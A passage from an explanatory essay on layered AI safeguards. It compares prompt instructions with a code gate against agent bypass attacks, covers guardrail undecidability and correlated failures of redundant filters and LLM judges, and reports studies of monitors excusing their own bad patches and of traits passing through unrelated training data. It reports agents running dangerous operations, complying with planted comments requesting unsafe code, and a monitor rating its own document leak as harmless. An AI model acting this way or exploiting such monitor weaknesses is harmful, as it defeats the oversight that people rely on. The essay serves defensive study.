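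Jing tested the much simpler approach of instructing the policy model to get explicit approval before any dangerous action. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra all received this instruction, and each decided what to do in 150 of the cases, five times per case. Together, they permitted 78.1% of the plainly dangerous operations and 94.7% of the bypass attacks.

Jing's counting method makes the models look worse than they were. When a model asked for permission, Jing counted the action as executed, assuming that no person was present and the agent would approve its own request. But the models were following their instructions when they asked. Astra, for example, refused nothing but asked for approval in 32.7% of its calls. If an attentive person had been there to answer, some of these recorded failures would have been successes. Jing counted the gate's requests for approval the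 same way, so the comparison between prompt and code is fairer than the 78.1% figure alone.

The 78.1% and 7.7% figures are not directly comparable, because the first concerns plainly dangerous operations and the second concerns bypass attacks. For bypass attacks, the figures are 94.7% with a prompt and 7.7% with the full system. For plainly dangerous operations, the full system's counterpart to the 78.1% appears to be its "false allow" rate of 23.0%, which matches 17 of the 74 cases. Code still did far better on both, though the models judged a smaller sample of cases and the system's figures rely partly on the simulation.

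The models were inconsistent too. Jing used the setting that minimises random variation, but repeated runs of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model. The gate always gives the same verdict for the same action and rules, whichever model proposed the action.

Jing concludes that "a prompt is a request, not an enforcement mechanism", which is close to Madison's complaint about parchment barriers. A prompt and the gate differ partly in what an attacker has to do. A prompt and an attacker's text both reach the model as words, and the model may give the attacker's words more weight. Persuasive wording has no effect on the gate, so the attacker has to find an action that the rules fail to cover. The 36 attacks that got past the four-role design show that such actions exist.

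Jing suggests adding a language model to the gate, arguing that rules and models have different blind spots. A model may understand a disguised command that the rules miss, and a claim of authority that would sway a model has no effect on the rules. The idea is plausible, but Jing did not test the combination, and the results so far give it limited support. Even Opus 5, the most cautious of the three models on bypass attacks, stopped only six of 59.

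### Which rules a guard can enforce exactly

Jing's rules could be better, but there is a limit to what better rules can achieve. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves where that limit lies. In the paper, a guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. Either condition is easy to meet alone, by blocking everything or by blocking nothing.

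Their main theorem concerns a model that can produce any finite string of text. For such a model, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes and correctly determines whether an output breaks the policy. An exact guard would itself be such an algorithm. If a guard made only finitely many mistakes, a programmer could make it exact by adding a list of corrections. So when a policy is undecidable, every guard, including one that is itself a language model, is wrong about infinitely many outputs.

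Many rules people would like to enforce are undecidable. Suppose a rule forbids any program that would ever delete a certain file. For any program P, one can write a second program that simulates P and deletes the file if P finishes. To judge the second program correctly, a guard would have to determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program, so no guard can enforce the rule exactly by inspecting programs before they run.

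Monitoring a program as it runs is much easier than predicting what it will do, because the monitor can stop the program when it tries to delete the file. Amer and colleagues show that such a monitor is exact if its designers can list the harmful actions in advance and if it observes every action and can stop each one.

| Rule | Can a guard or monitor enforce it exactly? |
|---|---|
| No output contains a phrase from a fixed list | Yes |
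| A running program never performs a listed action | Yes, if the monitor sees every action and can stop it |
| No program that would perform a listed action passes inspection | Not in general; yes if every program must finish within a known number of steps |
| No output is a false statement of arithmetic | No |
| A running program never hands over text that breaks an undecidable rule | No |

This helps explain why the sandbox added so much to Jing's system. The gate has to infer what a command will do from the command itself, while the sandbox only has to catch a write as it happens. The sandbox did not stop the deletion on the second disk volume because one of the conditions failed.

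Even exact enforcement only guarantees that the system follows the rule as written. Three of the five attacks that took effect in Jing's real runs deleted files inside the workspace, where the sandbox permits deletion, so a flawless sandbox with the same boundary would also have allowed them. In the earlier example of the agent that deletes a shared database, a monitor can enforce a ban on deleting anything outside the project folder, but not a ban on deleting anything a colleague still needs, because nobody can translate the second ban into a list of actions.

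The theorem is also easy to overstate. Real models stop at a maximum length, so they have a finite number of possible outputs, and an exact guard for them exists in principle. For an undecidable policy, though, no general method can construct that guard from the length limit. The theorem also does not account for how likely each output is. A filter could misjudge infinitely many texts and still make very few mistakes in ordinary use if those texts never come up. Amer and colleagues therefore reject the conclusion that guardrails are ineffective.

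A low average error rate is less reassuring when someone is searching for the errors. If α is the probability that a given use comes from an attacker, σ the probability that the attacker then gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ the least damage such an output does, the expected loss per use is at least α·σ·λ. Suppose one conversation in a million comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time, and each success does at least $10 million of damage. The expected loss is at least $5 per conversation, even if the guard never makes a mistake with anyone else.

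If the policy is undecidable and the model can produce any text, a guard strict enough to block everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. Amer and colleagues point out that these could include a warning or a remedy that someone needs, so a developer can't assume that blocking too much is safe. For rules about what a text means or what effect it has, they recommend stating which errors are tolerable, at what rate, under what use and against what kind of attacker, and naming who reviews the cases the guard gets wrong.

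## Separately built systems that fail on the same cases

Since a guard for a complicated rule will get some outputs wrong, a developer might ask a second team to build another guard without seeing the first, and hope that the two make different mistakes. Decades ago, software engineers tried the same idea, called N-version programming, for aircraft and nuclear reactor software. Several teams write a program from the same specification, a computer runs every version on the same input, and the system uses the majority answer. Engineers calculated the reliability of these systems by assuming that separately written versions fail independently. If they do, two versions that each fail once in a thousand runs will fail together once in a million.

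### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Industry adopted the method before anyone had properly tested that assumption. The Airbus A310 ran two programs for its wing slats and flaps and disconnected the system if the programs disagreed. Swedish State Railways used a similar arrangement around Gothenburg, where a disagreement turned the signals red. Someone even suggested that hobbyists could supply versions by mail order, on the grounds that the vote would remove their mistakes.

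Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption statistically. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. For each input, a program had to produce 241 yes-or-no results, some of them answers to geometric questions such as whether a set of echoes fits inside a given circle.

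The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and they emailed their questions so that nobody would pick up a hint in conversation. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have filtered the same fault out of all of them. Finally, Knight and Leveson ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another, heavily tested program.

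Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own rate, the expected number would have been about 127. At least three programs failed on 704 inputs, compared with an expected number of less than one. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

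To check whether chance could explain the excess, Knight and Leveson calculated

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1−P))

Here K is the number of inputs on which two or more programs failed, n is the total number of inputs, and P is the probability of such a failure on a given input if the programs fail independently. z is the distance between the observed and expected counts, in standard deviations. A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level, and the actual value was 100.51.

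Programs written at different universities still failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them. The error correlation φ for this pair is about 0.59. The Irvine program would have been useless as a backup for the Virginia program. The reverse arrangement would have worked better, because the Virginia program correctly handled 613 of the 936 inputs on which the Irvine program failed.

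Some of the shared mistakes were simple. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student checked whether the angle at one of the points was zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does at the limited precision the programs used. This mistake caused a joint failure on only eight inputs, however.

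Knight and Leveson report in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that faults in unrelated parts of two programs could still make both fail on the same input. A reviewer who looks for identical mistakes in two designs may therefore misjudge how often they fail together.

### The dispute over the experiment

The reply mainly answers criticism from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students. It quotes the critics at length, but Knight and Leveson chose the quotations.

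The critics argued that the experiment had tested careless student programming on a small problem, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the shared faults. In a UCLA study of six flight-control programs written in six languages, developers removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA team had counted faults and never tested whether the programs failed independently. They added that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ. They had been accused of carelessness, but their own programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. Their best evidence came from a NASA-led group that tested 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected independence. John Kelly,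 one of the critics, belonged to that group.

Another objection was that three programs giving three different wrong answers shouldn't count as a failure, because the lack of a majority shows that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no answer when it needs one has failed. That is right for an aircraft in flight, but a chatbot can often withhold a reply safely, so a developer could block whenever two filters disagree. This doesn't help when both filters miss, because each gives only a yes or no, so two wrong filters agree with each other.

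The experiment was limited because most of the programmers had little professional experience, the longest program had 1,004 lines, and everyone worked on the same task. Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other programs.

They also did not conclude that extra versions are useless. According to the reply, single programs failed about 700 times per million inputs on average, while groups of three that voted failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed only about once. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) add in *Modelling software design diversity* that some of the groups were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs, so the average improvement does not guarantee that any particular group will do better.

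Recent studies examine the same question for software written by AI. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the experiment with coding agents in place of students and finds that groups of versions again beat single programs on average. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examines programs that twelve language models wrote for 224 problems. It notes that earlier research mostly measured the correctness or variety of such code, neither of which shows whether two programs fail independently.

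### Why isolated teams produce joint failures

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already explained how programs can fail together even if their developers never communicate. Their model considers all the programs that developers might write to a given specification and defines θ(x) as the share that would fail on input x. For safeguards, x is a harmful request and θ(x) is the probability that a filter built to a given brief misses it.

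Suppose two teams work in perfect isolation, so that their filters are two random draws from this population. On a particular request, the probability that both miss is θ(x) times θ(x), so for that request the filters are independent. The joint miss rate is the average of this product over all the harmful requests that arrive:

P(both miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E is the average and Var is the variance. A developer who multiplies the two miss rates gets (E[θ])². Because a variance is never negative, this figure is either correct or too low. Eckhardt and Lee proved that it is correct only if θ is the same for every input that occurs.

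Two filters can fail independently on any given request and still not be independent overall. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, explains this with an emergency cooling system that has two pumps of the same type. If one pump fails to start, the conditions are probably hard on pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too. Similarly, when one filter misses a request, the request was probably difficult, so the other filter is more likely to miss it too.

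Suppose 90% of harmful requests each have a 1% chance of getting past a filter, and the other 10% each have a 91% chance. For 1,000 harmful requests, the average results are as follows.

| | Easy requests | Hard requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Missed by each filter | 9 | 91 | 100 (10%) |
| Missed by both | 0.1 | 82.8 | 82.9 (8.3%) |

Independent filters would have a joint miss rate of 1%. Of the 100 requests that get past the first filter, 91 are hard, so the second filter stops only about 17 of the 100. The correlation φ is 0.81. The same formula applies to the earlier example of two filters that were weak in a rare language, but the weakness here is more severe.

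Adding more filters of the same kind helps little. A third lowers the joint miss rate from 8.3% to 7.5%. With ten, the rate is still 3.9%, far above Dung and Mai's figure of one in ten billion for unrelated safeguards.

These figures assume that any one filter can block a request. If the developer instead takes a majority vote among three filters, the miss rate is 9.8%, hardly better than a single filter's 10%, because most filters are wrong on a hard request and usually outvote any filter that is right.

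The model is hard to use in practice because nobody can list all the filters that might have been built, so a developer can't calculate θ for a new one. The formula also gives an average over possible pairs, and a particular pair may do better or worse. The model shows why multiplying miss rates is unsafe, but it doesn't provide a better number.

A developer can get that number by testing, but testing for rare failures takes a long time. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000 requires about 4,600 tests without a failure, and a rate below one in a million requires about 4.6 million. This helps explain the appeal of multiplying two systems' failure rates, which seems to let a developer claim a rate of one in a million after testing each system only to one in 1,000.

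### Building the layers differently on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee treated both versions as draws from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the two teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or test procedures. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the joint miss rate becomes

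P(both miss) = E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the methods tend to do badly on the same inputs and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, so two layers could in theory do better than independent ones.

Suppose one filter has trouble with requests in a rare language and the other with requests in computer code, and each of these groups makes up 10% of harmful requests. Each filter misses 91% of the group it has trouble with and 1% of everything else. The individual miss rates are still 10%, but the joint miss rate falls to 0.19%, below the 1% expected if the filters' misses were independent.

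With real methods, the cases that are harder for one are rarely the ones that are easier for the other. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming such a negative covariance in a real application. Littlewood and Miller had found one in data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which the later review calls rather contrived. The correlation was positive in the data from the 27 radar programs. Even so, if individual reliability is equal, two systems built by different methods should on average do better together than two built by the same method.

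That condition matters because a developer who chooses a method for being different may end up with worse filters. If the unusual method produces filters that miss far more requests overall, a pair of conventional filters can have the lower joint miss rate. Littlewood and colleagues also describe constructed cases in which three versions made by different methods do worse in a majority vote than three made by the same method.

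Isolating teams from each other can also leave mistakes in the requirements undetected. Boeing decided against multiple software versions for its 777 airliner because the separation would have restricted communication between software and systems engineers, which helps catch such mistakes. Two safety teams that never talk to each other could have the same problem. If the written definition of a harmful request omits an important case, both teams may follow it and build filters that let that case through.

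### Language models that give the same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how much the mistakes of language models from different companies differ. The study covered more than 350 models in all, using two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard tests, and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

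Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Two models that choose at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question will agree one time in three. With ten options, they would agree one time in nine. These baselines may be too low, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and two otherwise unrelated models could both choose them.

The 60% also measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer once both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so it isn't a value of φ and can't go into the formula for the joint miss rate. For safeguards that only output yes or no, the equivalent figure would always be 100%, because each case has only one wrong answer.

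Kim and colleagues found that models from the same provider, or with the same architecture (the design of the network), made more similar errors. This is unsurprising, since a provider is likely to reuse data and training methods across models. The concern about shared errors applies more directly to an overseer that has the same base model as the system it oversees.

More surprisingly, they found that larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different providers and had different architectures. This association has more than one possible explanation. Accurate models have mostly stopped making the mistakes peculiar to each of them, so their remaining errors may be on questions that are hard for every model. Knight and Leveson had similarly suggested that ordinary testing removed the one-off faults in their programs and left the shared ones. Errors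 in a test's answer key could also contribute, because models that correctly reject the official answer would all be marked wrong.

Improving two filters can make their misses more correlated. Suppose the filters in the earlier example had started out missing 20% of the easy requests and 91% of the hard ones. Each would miss 27.1% of all requests, both would miss 11.9%, and φ would be 0.23. If training then cut the misses on easy requests to 1% without helping on the hard ones, both would miss only 8.3%, but φ would rise to 0.81. The improved pair is safer, though its second filter stops only 17% of what gets past the first, compared with 56% before. A developer who measured the benefit of a second filter on older models might therefore overestimate it on newer ones.

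### Predicting joint errors from how models write

Testing every pair of models on every relevant task would be expensive, and outsiders often can't find out how a company trained its model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) looked for a sign of shared errors in the text that models produce. Tieman and Markou collected repeated answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and used a file compressor to compare the models.

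A compressor shortens text by exploiting patterns in it. If two answers share many patterns, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one alone. Tieman and Markou used a standard measure of this, the normalised compression distance:

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}

C is the compressed length, and xy is the two answers joined together. A low value means the answers have much in common. Some of this similarity comes from using the same characters equally often, so Tieman and Markou scrambled each answer 20 times and used the distances between scrambled answers to correct for it. The remaining similarity reflects how the models put text together. It is a clue that the models were built similarly, but we can't tell from it whether the cause is shared training data, later training or the way the models are run.

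The next step was to measure shared errors on ten separate sets of test questions. For each pair of models, they took the answers on which at least one model was wrong and calculated how often both were wrong with the same answer. Then they corrected for chance:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The expected value combines the two models' error rates with how often the other 36 models choose the same wrong answer. For example, if two models each err independently on 30% of questions, both are wrong in about 18% of the cases where at least one is. If the other models' wrong answers to these questions match half the time, the expected value is about 9%. An observed value of 20% would then give a κ of about 0.12.

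Pairs of models that wrote less alike shared fewer errors. Average κ was 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar writing patterns and 0.086 among the least similar. Similarity of meaning was a much poorer guide: across the corresponding groups, κ barely changed, from 0.141 to 0.139. After allowing for meaning and for the models' accuracy, the rank correlation between compression distance and κ was −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. (A rank correlation measures whether pairs that stand higher on one list tend to stand higher or lower on the other.)

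The correlation was negative on all ten sets of questions, which makes a fluke less likely, although the intervals for six of the individual results included zero. But the correlation is weak, at −0.216, and accounts for only about 5% of the variation in ranks that remains after the adjustments. Even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would predict. The test questions also had correct answers that a program could check, whereas an attacker's request is written to deceive. The compression measure might help a developer choose which models to try together, but the developer would still have to count the harmful requests that both miss.

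### Seven alignment techniques and their shared weaknesses

Dung and Mai raise the same problem for techniques that aim to make the policy model itself safe. They reasoned from the research literature about which of seven techniques would be vulnerable to each of seven conditions, and did not measure any failures.

Two of the techniques train a model on ratings from people or from another AI. In a third, two models debate before a human judge. In a fourth, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. The others break hard tasks into parts that people can supervise, intervene in a model's internal activations, or build a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own.

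Some weaknesses affect only one technique. Debate, for instance, may fail if it is easier to persuade people of falsehoods than of truths. Dung and Mai are more worried about general weaknesses, such as a sudden jump in what AI systems can do, because these could defeat several techniques at once. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many weaknesses but also differ notably.

They argue from this that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest. The software models support this only partly, because a different but much less reliable layer can result in a higher joint miss rate than a more reliable layer that shares the others' weaknesses. A list of shared failure conditions doesn't settle the choice, because it doesn't give the probability of each condition or the miss rates under it.

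According to Dung and Mai, the easiest techniques to combine are training on human or AI ratings, training by a weaker supervisor, and work on internal activations. These all fit the usual way of building language models, in which most abilities come from the base model, so a flaw in the base model could affect all of them. Debate and task splitting are harder to add because they assume that a model learns its abilities and its good behaviour in the same process.

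One of the seven conditions is nontechnical. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what a developer gives up to make a system safe, often some of its performance. A company unwilling to accept this loss may weaken or drop several safeguards at once, and a test that measured their joint miss rate while they were all running would not reveal this risk.

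## Overseers made from the same base model

For convenience, developers often use one base model for both the policy model and its overseer. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Attribution Bias* that coding agents review their own pull requests (proposals to add code to a project), and that some safety systems ask a model to approve its own output before a user sees it. The two roles then share weights (the numbers set by training), and may also share the conversation in which the model did the work.

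### Judges that favour similar models

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI judge gives higher marks to models that resemble it. They needed a measure of resemblance that doesn't confuse it with skill, as counting agreements does. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on about 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated.

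Their measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, written κₚ), has the same form as Tieman and Markou's κ, but the expected value is the agreement between two unrelated models of the same accuracy. For questions with m answer options,

expected = a₁·a₂ + (1−a₁)(1−a₂)/(m−1)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. The first term is the chance that both choose it. The second is the chance that both choose the same wrong option, assuming each model spreads its remaining probability evenly. The observed agreement is the chance that the models choose the same option if each picks at random according to its own probabilities. A κₚ of 0 means the models agree no more than expected, and 1 is the maximum.

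Suppose two strong models assign the correct option an average probability of 80% on four-option questions, and their observed agreement is 75%. Two weaker models assign it 50% on average, and their observed agreement is 52%. Both pairs have a κₚ of 0.28, because the strong pair's expected agreement is also higher, at 65% compared with 33% for the weak pair.

Like the chance baselines for the leaderboards, the even spread is a simplification that can make unrelated models score somewhat above 0. For layers that only output yes or no, this problem disappears and CAPA reduces to an older measure called error consistency. If two such layers have the same miss rate on a set of harmful cases, their error consistency on that set equals φ.

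To test the judges, Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 hard questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate how similar each model was to each judge. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84.

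Part of that correlation arises because better models deserve higher marks and also resemble good judges more closely. After Goel and colleagues controlled for each model's accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, and all remained statistically significant. In one example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice versions and the Llama model 51%.

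Shared mistakes could explain this more simply than favouritism does. A judge without an answer key has to rely on what it would have answered itself, so a wrong answer looks right if the judge would have made the same mistake. The experiment doesn't separate this from a preference for familiar-looking answers, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation they found doesn't establish a cause. Either way, the judge passes an error that a less similar judge might have caught.

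Similarity also matters when one model trains another, because a supervisor can't correct mistakes that it shares with the model it trains. In a further experiment, small models labelled data for training larger ones, across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose by 7.4 percentage points from 75.1%, and they gained more where the small model's errors were less like their own. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

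Choosing a judge from another company may help less as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate models had more similar errors, which is consistent with what Kim and colleagues found across providers. Similarity rose only slightly with question difficulty, whereas it should rise steeply if the cause were that strong models err only on questions that are hard for everyone. The link between accuracy and similarity was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that later training contributes to it. But all of these models date from early 2025 or before, and the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, so it gives no value of φ for harmful requests.

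### The same action in a fresh context

Khullar and colleagues kept the action the same and changed how it was presented to the monitor. A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, some labelled as the user's and some as its own. In the baseline, the action appears in the user's turn of a new conversation. In the other setups, the model rates the action in the same turn that produced it or in answer to a follow-up question. The researchers call the model's greater leniency in these setups self-attribution bias.

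Khullar and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In one task, a model wrote a patch (a small change to a program) to fix a real software fault and then rated the patch's correctness out of ten. The project's own tests were used to determine whether the patch was correct. The researchers chose faults that a weaker model had failed to fix, so that many patches would be plausible but wrong.

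They used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the monitor separated correct patches from incorrect ones. AUROC is the probability that the monitor rates a randomly chosen correct patch higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| How the model received its own patch | AUROC | Pairs ranked wrongly, per 100 |
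|---|---|---|
| In a fresh context | 0.99 | 1 |
| As its own earlier turn | 0.92 | 8 |
| In the same turn as it wrote the patch | 0.89 | 11 |

Ratings of correct patches changed little, but ratings of incorrect patches rose, so the bias was greatest on the patches the monitor was most needed to catch. The paper's text attributes these figures to Claude Sonnet 4, but the chart's caption describes GPT-5 rating its own code.

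In a second task, on security, Khullar and colleagues planted code comments that appeared to come from the program's maintainers and asked for unsafe code. They kept only the patches in which the model had complied, then asked a monitor whether to approve each one. In one setting, the monitor was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the monitor's own work. The ratio alone doesn't show how large the danger is, since a rise from 2% to 10% and one from 15% to 75% are both fivefold.

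In a simulation where an assistant handles company email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a confidential document leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but rated the same leak at 0 when it was the model's own earlier action. Shifts toward higher risk ratings for a model's own actions also occurred, but they were five to ten times less common. Letting a model reason more before answering had no consistent effect.

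The bias appeared mainly when a model produced an action and then rated it in the same conversation. The same prompts usually had much less effect for patches by other models. Telling the model who wrote the code hardly affected the bias. When the action stayed in the user's turn and the prompt only stated that the monitor or another model had written it, the average ratings were typically within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. Removing names from the prompt would therefore achieve little.

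This makes the bias easy to overlook in testing. To make tests repeatable, developers usually run each candidate monitor on a fixed set of actions, often from other models. In the patch task, the follow-up arrangement had an AUROC of 0.99 on another model's code, as good as the fresh context. A monitor tested this way would perform worse in use, and a threshold chosen from the test would let through more bad patches than planned.

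A developer can easily remedy this by copying the action and the relevant record into a new conversation and asking the same model to judge the action there, without changing any weights. The main drawback is that the computer has to process the record again, which a follow-up question in the original conversation avoids.

However, a fresh context gives the monitor no new knowledge. A coding agent might delete a shared database because the folder's name suggests a temporary copy. In the original conversation, the monitor may excuse the deletion because it was its own act. A new conversation removes that reason, but the same weights may still draw the same wrong inference from the folder's name. Goel and colleagues' judges graded standalone answers and still gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. Little error remained in the patch task once the context was fresh, but that task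 covers only one kind of coding fault. Khullar and colleagues did not study long tasks with many turns, and they could examine naturally arising, severely harmful actions only to a limited extent.

The result also suggests that AI systems checking one another can fail without the collusion critics worry about. The monitors excused their own actions, although Khullar and colleagues thought it very unlikely that any of them was scheming. A monitor that passes its own model's bad work therefore isn't necessarily colluding with it, and developers still have to check for this leniency after ruling out collusion.

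### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training data can also make two models resemble each other. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning," in which a model acquires a trait from text that seems unrelated to that trait.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct one copy of a model, the teacher, to love cats. They ask it to continue lists of numbers, then remove any answers that refer to the trait. They train a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists and ask it 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal is. The student may now name cats far more often than it did before training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" as an example reply.

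The filter rules out mentions of cats in the data as the explanation. Cloud and colleagues also shuffled the teacher's numbers across its answers, which kept every number but destroyed their order. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that this sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, so the signal there seems to depend on the order of the numbers. In another control, the student came from a different base model than the teacher, and the trait was largely not passed on.

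Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under suitable conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights in a direction aligned with the teacher. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose learning to love cats changed the teacher's weights by a small amount d. On an input x, this changes the teacher's output by J(x)d, where the matrix J(x) records how much each weight affects each part of the output. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its weights move in the direction

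s = J(x)ᵀJ(x)d

The overlap between the two movements is

d·s = |J(x)d|² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever x is. A list of numbers works as well as a sentence about cats, provided the change affects how the teacher continues the list. A student built from a different base model has a different J, and the overlap can be negative or zero.

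The calculation gives only the direction of one small training step, not the size of the effect after full training. It also doesn't prove that a trait can never pass between different base models.

### How far a trait can cross to another base model

Later experiments showed that a trait can sometimes pass between models with different bases. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students, one Qwen and one Llama, on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama student named them in only a few per cent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. The paper ran each of these settings only once, but two runs per student on a smaller dataset showed the same gap.

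Tang and colleagues distinguished between different meanings of "the same model". They used small open models from the Pythia and OLMo families, some of which started from the same random weights or read their first training data in the same order. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a model without the animal preference. The table shows the share of students that were more likely than any control to name the target animal, and the median gain of those students over their matched controls.

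| What the teacher's and student's base models shared | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same Pythia model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial random weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer exceeded chance in all these conditions, so it doesn't require a shared base model, but sharing one made the effect far stronger. The medians leave out students that failed to beat the controls, which makes the weaker conditions look better than they were. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models tended to follow long training that damaged the students' general language ability.

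The advantage of a shared base model depended on the training method. In a second set of experiments, the student wrote the text and learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token. Pairs from the same model then had no consistent advantage, and a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. The kind of data also matters. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between different models when the training prompts cover a broad range of subjects. Ordinary training data fits that description better than lists of numbers do.

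Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. But Tang and colleagues found the effect in Pythia when they trained all the weights. They also replaced the teacher's lists with random ones that kept only the frequency of each number. The random lists preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. The Pythia result conflicts with what the shuffling control suggested.

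Most of these experiments used harmless preferences, such as a preference for cats. *Beyond Owls* (2026) instead tested an ability, counting letters in words. The teacher was a Qwen model that had learned this skill, and the student was a copy of the original model trained on the teacher's answers to general instructions. The student got better at counting letters, while a control student, trained on answers from a model without the letter-counting training, stayed at the original 26.6% accuracy.

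### A judge that passes on its own traits

In many training methods, a judge only rates what the student writes, but a trait can pass through those ratings too. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral student write several continuations of each number list. They compared the probability a judge assigned to each continuation with and without an instruction to love a certain animal, and used the difference to label the best and worst continuation of each list. Training on these labels raised the student's preference for the animal, and training on the reversed labels lowered it. Judge and student were both copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. The effect was uneven across the three animals tested, and the main method used the judge's internal probabilities rather than the written verdict an ordinary judge would give.

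Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found the same with numerical scores. Their student wrote invented words or numbers, and its only feedback was the judge's score. They tried 48 combinations of student, judge, type of text and pair of animals, and excluded two because the student's text was unsuitable. They established transfer in 17 of the remaining 46 at a 5% false-discovery rate. The shifts were small. In one combination, the relative likelihood of the names "jerboa" and "badger" changed by about 7%. Judges with a preference for rude, harsh or persuasive answers could also pass on those dispositions. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the student and judge came from different model families, although they could have missed a small effect.

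These results matter for a developer who uses the same model to score the policy model during training and to monitor it later. The training could make the policy model's dispositions more like the monitor's, and the two might then overlook the same things. This is only a possibility, because neither study tested the judge as a monitor.

### A classifier trained on its own family's text

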